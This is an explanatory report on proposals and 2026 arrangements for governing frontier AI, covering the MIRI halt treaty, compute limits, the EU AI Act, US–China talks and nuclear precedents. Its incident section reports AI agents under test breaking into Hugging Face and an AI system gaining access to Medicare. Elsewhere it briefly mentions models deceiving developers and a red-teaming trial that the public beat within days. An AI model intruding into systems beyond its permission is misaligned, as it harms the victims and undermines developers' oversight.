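The draft restricts research because better algorithms would erode its limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²², the level below which training isn't monitored, in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). Anyone with 16 H100s could then train such a model in a week without telling the authorities. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall to that level in about 8.4 years.

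The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. To preserve protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about 5 after one year and to one after two and a half years. Eventually consumer computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

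Newer estimates mostly point to faster progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the annual fall at roughly twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers the rate from models' scores, training compute and release dates, has a central estimate of about sixfold, or about ninefold for frontier models alone. Its uncertainty ranges from no fall to fiftyfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold from several studies.

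| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | Years until one chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 9-fold | Frontier models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.1 | 1.3 |
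| 60-fold | High end in Barnett | 1.1 | 0.7 |

These calculations assume that progress continues at a constant rate whatever the size of the training runs, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger runs, so part of the measured progress may have come from growing compute budgets. If so, progress would slow under a treaty that stopped budgets from growing, and 4.2 years would be too short an estimate. But progress can also arrive in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would shorten the 4.2 years to about 2.4.

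The choice of rate matters a great deal for a halt of a year or two but hardly matters for one of decades, because even a twofold fall makes the monitoring ineffective in less than seven years. The case for restricting research is therefore strong if one wants a long halt, even without the most alarming estimates.

The draft treaty would ban or control research into more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. It would permit work on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling. The research restrictions have a precedent in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government.

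Ideas are harder to check than chips. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. It helps that the profession is small. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers need compute to test their ideas, which gives inspectors another way to detect banned research. It also expects much of this research to be taken over by AI systems, which have no employment records and can't blow the whistle as a worried engineer can.

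The ban could be useful even if it were imperfectly enforced. If it slowed algorithmic progress to a quarter of its usual pace, the 4.2 years would become about 17. At the ninefold rate, the same ban would provide a little over eight years.

### When existing models become too dangerous to use

The draft allows people to keep using existing AI. But Scher and colleagues say controls must cover use as well as training once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, or one that can substantially automate AI research. A model that automates research could find more efficient algorithms and help its owners get round the limits on hardware.

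Controlling the use of models is much harder than controlling their training. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about a terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could run one of these models. Even if the owner of a dangerous model deleted it, they couldn't prove to other states that no copies remained.

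In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously meet the condition. Barnett reached the same view in August 2026 and would still permit the use of existing systems, but he was one of the four people who wrote the draft, so his judgement is not independent confirmation. He defines a "catastrophically dangerous" model broadly, to include models that can cause catastrophic harm directly, models that can substantially help to develop others that do, and models that someone could modify to do either.

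This definition is so broad that some models of late 2026 may meet it. Some large companies claimed in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code, and models have improved since. No one has defined when help with code becomes substantial automation of research. Current tests cannot certify a model as safe, so they could not show that it falls short of that threshold either. A government that signed the treaty now would be wise to plan for controls on use from the start.

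Under such controls, inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as weapons design or AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models. Both approaches would require monitoring even very small groups of chips, and neither could recall models that developers have already released to the public. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the draft's 10²⁴ limit, many of them freely available. The draft accepts that people will keep using these models and aims only to prevent major modifications.

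### Hidden projects and other kinds of AI

A secret project would need chips that the inspectors had missed. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 1,000 of them stayed hidden, they could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of today's largest, would take the same chips more than three years. Ten thousand chips could finish it in about four months, but intelligence services could probably find a site that large. Chip tracking therefore can't prevent every violation, but it would slow a hidden project trying to go beyond today's frontier by scale alone. Better algorithms would remove much of this protection, so the research ban matters too.

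A pause can also become easier to cheat on over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the number of chips keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can catch up faster, and the other side has less time to respond. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but one that starts cheating after two years needs only 5.7 months. The shorter this time is, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last almost 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement not worth joining at all.

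Gan presents these numbers as an illustration rather than a forecast, and tests them on a different plan, in which the two countries pause at the level of top human experts. But the mechanism would also apply to the MIRI draft, which lets chip production continue. The draft partly addresses this by letting the council cap the number of new AI chips each year. Destroying the existing chips and shutting the factories would give a much longer warning, perhaps a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided this wasn't worth losing everything people could do with current AI.

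A different kind of AI might not need many chips. The draft defines AI broadly, so that researchers cannot escape the rules by abandoning today's methods, and it allows the technical body to restrict other approaches if they start to look promising. But a few people with ordinary computers could pursue such an approach, and Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would fail if they succeeded. A milder version of the problem already exists, because recent "reasoning" models perform better when they run for longer, even without extra training.

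Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and sorts them by how reversible they are. A refusal to accept inspections is reversible, because a later government can accept them. The spread of chips is difficult to reverse. Algorithmic progress, a new kind of AI, and the creation or release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. This is a reason to act early even if one is unsure that a halt is necessary, because a government can lift a limit it regrets much more easily than it can reverse algorithmic progress or a model's release.

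If the research ban holds and existing models are harmless enough to use, the draft would probably prevent the catastrophe it was written for, a superintelligence that nobody can control. It would not make the technology fully safe, because people could still misuse existing models.

### What the halt leaves to do, and when to end it

Scher and colleagues want a long halt because nobody knows how difficult alignment is. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, and that people would have to trust results from systems that might not be aligned.

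Solving alignment would not be enough to end the halt. Scher and colleagues name the concentration of power, mass unemployment and human misuse of AI among the problems that would remain, and expect governments to need years or longer to deal with them. A halt keeps more capable AI from making these problems worse, but someone still has to design the tax systems, the labour policies and the checks on whoever controls the technology. Some of the pressure to do so might disappear once the most alarming systems were ruled out.

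The draft suggests several conditions for lifting the limits: years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global supervision. It leaves the details open. Finke examines how states could decide that these conditions had been met, giving most weight to whether a test measures the actual risk.

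A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it doesn't depend on whether the risk has fallen, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. States could instead wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage one, and years without incidents under the limits are weak evidence of what would happen without them. States could also leave the decision to a council of experts, but it might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments that appointed it.

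Research milestones would be the most accurate test, but no one knows how to write them. Finke gives an example of how easily one could go wrong. In one set of trials, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If treaty members had accepted the first result as a milestone, they would have lifted the limits too early.

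Because of these difficulties, Finke would leave the conditions to a new organisation. If the members could not agree on its proposal by the end of the five-year term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. One impatient member could apparently end the halt by refusing an extension, whereas under the MIRI draft one cautious member can prolong it indefinitely, because the limits stay in place until the council agrees to change them.

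What the five-year term achieves also depends heavily on whether research continues. At the threefold rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls 243-fold in five years. Developers who obeyed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could then build what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, roughly the scale of the current frontier. Without a research ban, the limit would therefore restrict little by the time the members decided whether to lift it.

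### Could states agree to it and enforce it?

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argued against binding AI agreements ten months before the draft appeared. One of their arguments is that countries with different values will never agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, since people disagree about this even within one country. The draft mostly avoids this problem, because states would only have to agree on a number of operations and a number of chips. The problem remains in the research ban, where officials would have to judge whether a project would "materially advance" towards superintelligence.

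They also doubt that inspectors could do their job. Nuclear weapons need parts that are scarce, expensive and bulky, whereas AI is becoming cheaper, and they argue that checking it would require access to models, data and code that companies and armies won't give. The draft has a good answer for large training runs, which still need thousands of specialised chips from a few factories, but its answer on secrecy is weaker. It would have inspectors read the code and data of every run in the middle band, and would subject military data centres to monitoring. To make this acceptable, Scher and colleagues allow gentler methods at sensitive sites, but those are also the sites where a government would hide a secret project.

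McBride and Thierer also argue that authoritarian states will either sign and cheat or not sign at all. China had recently refused to endorse even a non-binding document on military AI. If the United States limited itself, they write, rivals would catch up or overtake it. In Gan's model, too, a leader that stops alone is overtaken within about a year. But the draft treaty binds both countries, gives China an equal veto, and by its own account gives up the American lead. China would gain more from those terms than from most arms-control offers, so Washington may be harder to persuade than Beijing.

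Beijing could also sign in good faith and still fail to comply. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local officials who depended on heavy industry under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials in a province with a prized AI company would have similar motives. The draft's foreign inspectors would help at declared sites, but they would need local cooperation to find undeclared ones.

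If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that no government would cheat if it understood the danger, because it would be racing towards its own death. North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them, since its leaders want to survive. A leader who did not understand the danger would still face a coalition of powers that saw the project as a threat to their lives and were ready to use force.

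This works only if leaders are close to certain that superintelligence would kill them. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that some state might gamble on superintelligence if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments agree. But a government reckless enough to gamble at 5% might well gamble at 10%, and enforcing the treaty would then require force against states that had understood the argument and disagreed with it.

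McBride and Thierer reject the estimates. They consider talk of existential danger overblown and cite research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. That research covered models from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about current systems and weaker evidence about superintelligence. The evidence for existential danger is largely expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. This evidence is enough to justify preparing for a halt by counting chips and developing ways to monitor them, but probably not to convince every government that could build superintelligence that doing so would be suicide.

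## The rules and talks of 2026

No government adopted the MIRI draft in 2026, and no other global regime came into force. The existing measures are binding laws, voluntary promises and talks between the United States and China. The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious of the binding laws, but China, South Korea and California also have them.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
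| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any company that offers such a model in the EU | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; removal from the EU market |
| US order on pre-release review, June | Developers that volunteer | The US government | None |
| White House accord, September | Six American companies | Auditors that the companies choose | None |
| US–China incident channel, September | Two governments | Nobody | None |
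| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, November | Two governments | Nobody | None |

### Europe's law

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats a general-purpose model as a product on the European market, so an American or Chinese developer that offers its model to Europeans must comply, wherever it trained the model. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to write technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open models are mostly exempt from the first two duties.

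Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties under the Act. The term covers risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the European market, public health, safety or society as a whole. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can add others. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

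The word "systemic" is slightly misleading. It means that harm from one model could spread widely because many people and products depend on that model. Each model's developer is still responsible for that model alone, so the Act is mainly a law about model safety, with some features of a regime for technology safety.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model or appoint experts to do so, require changes, and order the model's withdrawal from the European market. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion. But the Commission cannot count chips or stop training runs in the United States or China. A developer that keeps its model out of Europe altogether has no duties under the Act.

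A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to send the Commission a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. It still covers a model sold to the public, but not a targeting system that an army builds on that model. The strictest AI law in force would therefore not cover software that tracks an enemy's submarines, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe fear could upset nuclear deterrence.

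### Washington's promises

In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety tests with the government. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order that lets developers submit frontier models for review before release. PPC Land (2026) described this as coming full circle in 17 months, a slight overstatement because the new review is voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed it.

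The White House accord followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, although its supporters call it "morally binding". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so it covers much more than superintelligence in the sense used so far.)

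Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text in which each company promises four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they don't break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The text adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

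The outside auditor is the most useful addition, since developers have mostly judged their own models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could pass quite different audits. The auditor also assesses only whether a company's controls work as the company intended, and a model could be too dangerous to release even if they all do.

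The signatories are all American, and a company can stop complying if it changes its mind. Some politicians want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Washington and Beijing

The talks with China began in May, when Trump visited Beijing and the two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September, during Xi Jinping's return visit, they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House calls a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls an "AI Dialogue", but their descriptions otherwise match almost word for word (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

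Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit produced no formal AI agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Such an exchange would be a modest, two-country version of the information-sharing regime that Ho and colleagues propose.

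EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Nuclear accidents already have reporting rules. The Soviet Union didn't announce the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, states had adopted a convention that requires a government to notify others if an accident could send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border, and lists the facts it must give. Nobody has published an equivalent definition of a reportable AI incident, so each government can decide that its own embarrassing incident isn't serious enough to mention.

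Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to keeping AI under human control but includes no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from the Czech outlet Centrum.cz.

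In November 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put it in a statement and the official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The new understanding covers more kinds of force, but its meaning is less certain. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough. For example, a commander might have to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole.

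Even a precisely worded understanding would be hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just accepted it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. A human would still formally make the decision, but the understanding would have changed little.

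### Cooperation alongside a race

Bessent said the understanding would not slow the competition. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy, because it wants to build its own supply chain. If it does, a future regime would need separate inspectors inside China to cover that second supply chain.

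The United States is also organising its allies. On 15 November, it signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains with nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom. China is not among the signatories listed in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. These ten countries could one day control chips on behalf of a global regime, but for now their cooperation serves the American side of the rivalry with China.

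Trump rejected a global regime at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, telling Asian and Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation". He also opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) also quotes him as calling AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need careful management. However, Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that after the summit he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

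The two remarks are compatible if Trump would accept a few limits agreed directly with China but no international body with power over American companies. That position would rule out the MIRI draft, which requires Chinese inspectors at American data centres, and probably an agency like the one Belfield proposes. His position could change, as it did on federal review of AI models. But a regime without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers, so his opposition matters more than almost any other leader's.

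At the start of December, the American and Chinese governments were preparing for the fourth meeting between Trump and Xi that year, and the news beforehand was mostly about military matters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes military talks in November on crisis communication and unsafe encounters at sea. Officials were also working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but progress was slow because the American administration was divided. If the two countries struggle to agree on rules for encounters between their forces after decades of discussion, a detailed agreement on AI is unlikely to come quickly.

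### The autonomous weapons talks

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a UN conference in Geneva failed to start negotiations on a treaty about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted those negotiations to begin in 2026. Instead, governments agreed to work until 2028 on a possible set of rules, without committing to make them binding.

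About 100 countries favoured binding rules on killer robots, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains. The ambassador of Brazil, one of seven countries that had proposed negotiations, complained that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

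The American position in Geneva doesn't strictly contradict what Bessent reported from Shenzhen. A strike by a drone that picks its own target may not count as a "major" military action, and a state can accept human control as a principle while refusing a treaty that would enforce it. Still, governments usually reveal more about their intentions when they are asked to sign a treaty than when they endorse a principle.

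The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. States did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after the same convention had produced only weak rules. More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and five European members decided to leave in 2025 because they feared Russia. A majority can create a strong rule this way, and the rule may influence even countries that never join. A treaty on frontier AI would achieve much less without the two countries where a few companies do most of the dangerous work.

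### Hugging Face and Medicare

Two incidents in 2026 suggest how far the existing rules reach. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It published that report on 26 August, the same day that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs.

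The EU already required developers to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine those who didn't. The code of practice's five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. Whether the duty applied is debatable, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, while the Commission's guidelines extend the duties for the riskiest models to their whole life, including development. California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their own developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify.

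Compensation would be uncertain too. The main American law against hacking applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and a developer could say it never intended its agents to do so. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but a court would have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology whose testing methods are still immature. New European rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software but allow individuals rather than companies to claim compensation.

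In the other incident, an AI system gained access in June to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. Australian law requires an organisation to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach of the personal data it holds is likely to cause serious harm. The organisation has 30 days to assess a suspected breach. But the duty falls on whoever holds the data, and an agency can't report a breach it doesn't know about.

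None of the year's new agreements would have closed this gap. Under the White House accord, companies are supposed to keep their models out of other people's systems, which closely fits both incidents, but reports under its four layers go to the company's own board, and no one is required to tell the victim. The US–China channel would not have helped, because Australia isn't a party to it. A report to the European Commission might have reached Australia if officials had chosen to pass it on.

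### What a global regime would have changed

A working global regime could have given Australia a right to be told about the intrusion. Suppose every developer had to inform an international body within five days of learning that its system had entered someone else's computers, and the body had to alert the affected government at once. If the developer had known in June, Australia would have heard by early July. But a reporting duty would make no difference if the developer did not notice until September. It took longer to identify the attacker at Hugging Face partly because OpenAI itself did not know for a week, and only better monitoring could have shortened that time.

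Outside inspection could help with that. Before a dangerous test begins, inspectors could check whether the agents can reach the internet and whether anyone is watching them. After an incident, they could demand the records. METR and Redwood had no such power when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, so another developer could have refused them. Inspectors might still overlook a weakness that the developer's own engineers had missed, but they would see mistakes at many companies and could warn other developers about them. Airlines have become safer partly because investigators share what they learn from each accident.

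Space law offers a model for liability. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid three million. A similar rule for AI would let Australia claim compensation from the developer's home state without proving what the developer intended. Governments that had to pay would also have a reason to supervise their companies more closely.

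Even so, a regime might not have prevented the incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their abilities, and most licensing proposals would require more tests of that kind. Unless the rules also specify how to contain a model during testing, licensing could create more chances for such accidents. Even the MIRI halt would, in most cases, leave existing agents like these in use.

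Neither incident came close to a catastrophe, so a regime could permit some accidents of this size and still provide technology safety. They matter more as practice for handling worse incidents. A developer that takes a week to recognise its own agents, or a government that waits months for news of an intrusion, will probably respond too slowly to a more serious one.

### What these instruments do not attempt

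The agreements of 2026 largely do not address the causes of war. The AI Act excludes military systems, and the White House accord covers companies' models, not military plans. The incident channel might prevent one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. But it would not settle who governs Taiwan, and two governments could fight over the island even with a human in charge of every major decision.

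Economic disruption gets even less attention. Europe's code of practice names four risks that developers must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The accord's list is shorter. A company could replace all its call-centre staff with a carefully audited model and comply with both. The omission is reasonable in rules about models, but few of the governments negotiating about AI have a plan for mass unemployment.

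These rules also don't cover other dangerous technologies, except where an AI model helps someone use them. The accord has companies watch for models that could assist with a biological weapon, but it gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory and doesn't apply to a biologist who doesn't need a model's help.

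## Nuclear weapons: fewer owners, the same rivalry

People who want a global AI regime often take the nuclear regime as their model. Belfield's proposal, for example, borrows an agency and a treaty from it. The nuclear regime is also old enough to judge by its results. It has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states below ten, but it has done far less about the reasons states want nuclear weapons or about the arsenals of the states that had them first.

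### The plan for common ownership

The earliest proposal went further than anything states later adopted. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

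Common ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any enrichment plant not run by the authority would have been a violation. When states may run their own plants, inspectors have to work out what each one is for. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, think the idea deserves another look for AI. They think an "International Monopoly" over the most advanced systems would need less invasive monitoring than limits on many separate developers, though states might lose some of their sovereignty.

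The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. It wanted nuclear weapons banned and the American bombs destroyed first, and it would not give up its veto. The Americans would not disarm until they were sure that nobody else could build a bomb. Either order required one side to trust the other. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A joint AI laboratory would raise the same problem, because the leading country would have to share its lead before it knew that its rivals had closed their own projects. The MIRI draft avoids part of this problem by having both powers stop together.

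### The bargain of 1968

By the time states agreed on a treaty, five had nuclear weapons, and the treaty aimed to stop that number growing. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections.

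In return, the states without weapons keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and may share in the equipment and knowledge it needs. Every member, including the five, promises to negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament.

The treaty sets more precise obligations for states without nuclear weapons than for the five recognised nuclear powers. A state without weapons has at most 18 months from the start of talks to bring its inspection agreement into force. The five have no deadline for disarming, no numerical target and no inspectors to measure their progress. Almost every country has still joined the treaty. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) reports 191 members. The treaty's members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

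### Counting uranium and plutonium

The core of the IAEA's system of checks, called "safeguards", is bookkeeping. A state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors then check, much as auditors do, that the opening stock, plus what arrived, minus what left, equals what they find. Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras and tamper-proof seals. Inspectors also take environmental samples, which can reveal work that the accounts omit. If a state's explanations aren't adequate, the agency can call for a special inspection.

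Accounts cover only the material that a state has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme despite having a full safeguards agreement, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea's declarations also proved incomplete. In May 1997, the IAEA's board therefore approved the Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state can accept or refuse.

The protocol extends inspectors' access to the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also collect samples outside declared locations. The state must report its fuel-cycle research and its manufacture of sensitive equipment. The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for disarmament, describes the change as a move from counting known material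 to forming a comprehensive picture of a state's nuclear work.

In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements and 137 of them also had the protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states, about four in ten of those with comprehensive agreements. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Many of the remaining states have hardly any nuclear industry, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. But it suggests that an AI inspectorate might need a long time before it could conclude that a country had no hidden data centres, and not just that the declared ones were in order.

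### How far chips resemble fissile material

Nuclear inspection is possible because every nuclear bomb needs fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium). Knowledge is much harder to contain. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, mentioned a method so simple that he didn't want to describe it. His remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs for homemade bombs. Such people lack the material, which the nuclear powers control fairly well.

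Proposals for AI regimes give chips the same role. The comparison holds in some respects and fails in others.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Several states, including poor ones such as North Korea | A few companies that depend on one another |
| Telling permitted from forbidden use | Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, while bombs typically use about 90% | The same chip can train a permitted model or a banned one |
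| Amount needed | Roughly constant for a given kind of bomb | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Result | One bomb, which explodes once | A model that its owner can copy without limit |

Chips are easier to control than nuclear material only on the supply side. Pakistan and North Korea both learned to enrich uranium, but no country can yet make the most advanced chips on its own. A chip regime could therefore start with more control over production than the IAEA has ever had.

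That control would weaken over time, which has no nuclear parallel. For decades, the IAEA has treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Suppose that amount had fallen threefold every year, as the MIRI draft assumes for training compute. After five years, 33 grams would be enough, a lump smaller than a sugar cube, and the errors in any large plant's accounts would be bigger than that.

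Emery-Xu and colleagues add that listing a state's cyber weapons for inspectors can ruin them, because they depend on secrecy, while counting its explosives leaves them as powerful as before. A government that uses AI to find weaknesses in its rivals' computers would therefore lose more from an inspection than one that stores missiles.

The largest difference is who gets inspected. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that the IAEA's methods apply largely to regional powers, and that the great powers have never accepted anything as invasive. American and Russian inspectors did visit each other's missile bases under the START treaties, but to count weapons rather than to look for secret research. The NPT could exempt five states and still cover most of the countries that might build a bomb. An AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China. The nuclear regime is therefore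 a good model for keeping other countries from catching up, but not for slowing the leaders.

### Nine owners instead of twenty

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that there might be ten such states by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine in 2026: the five recognised powers plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

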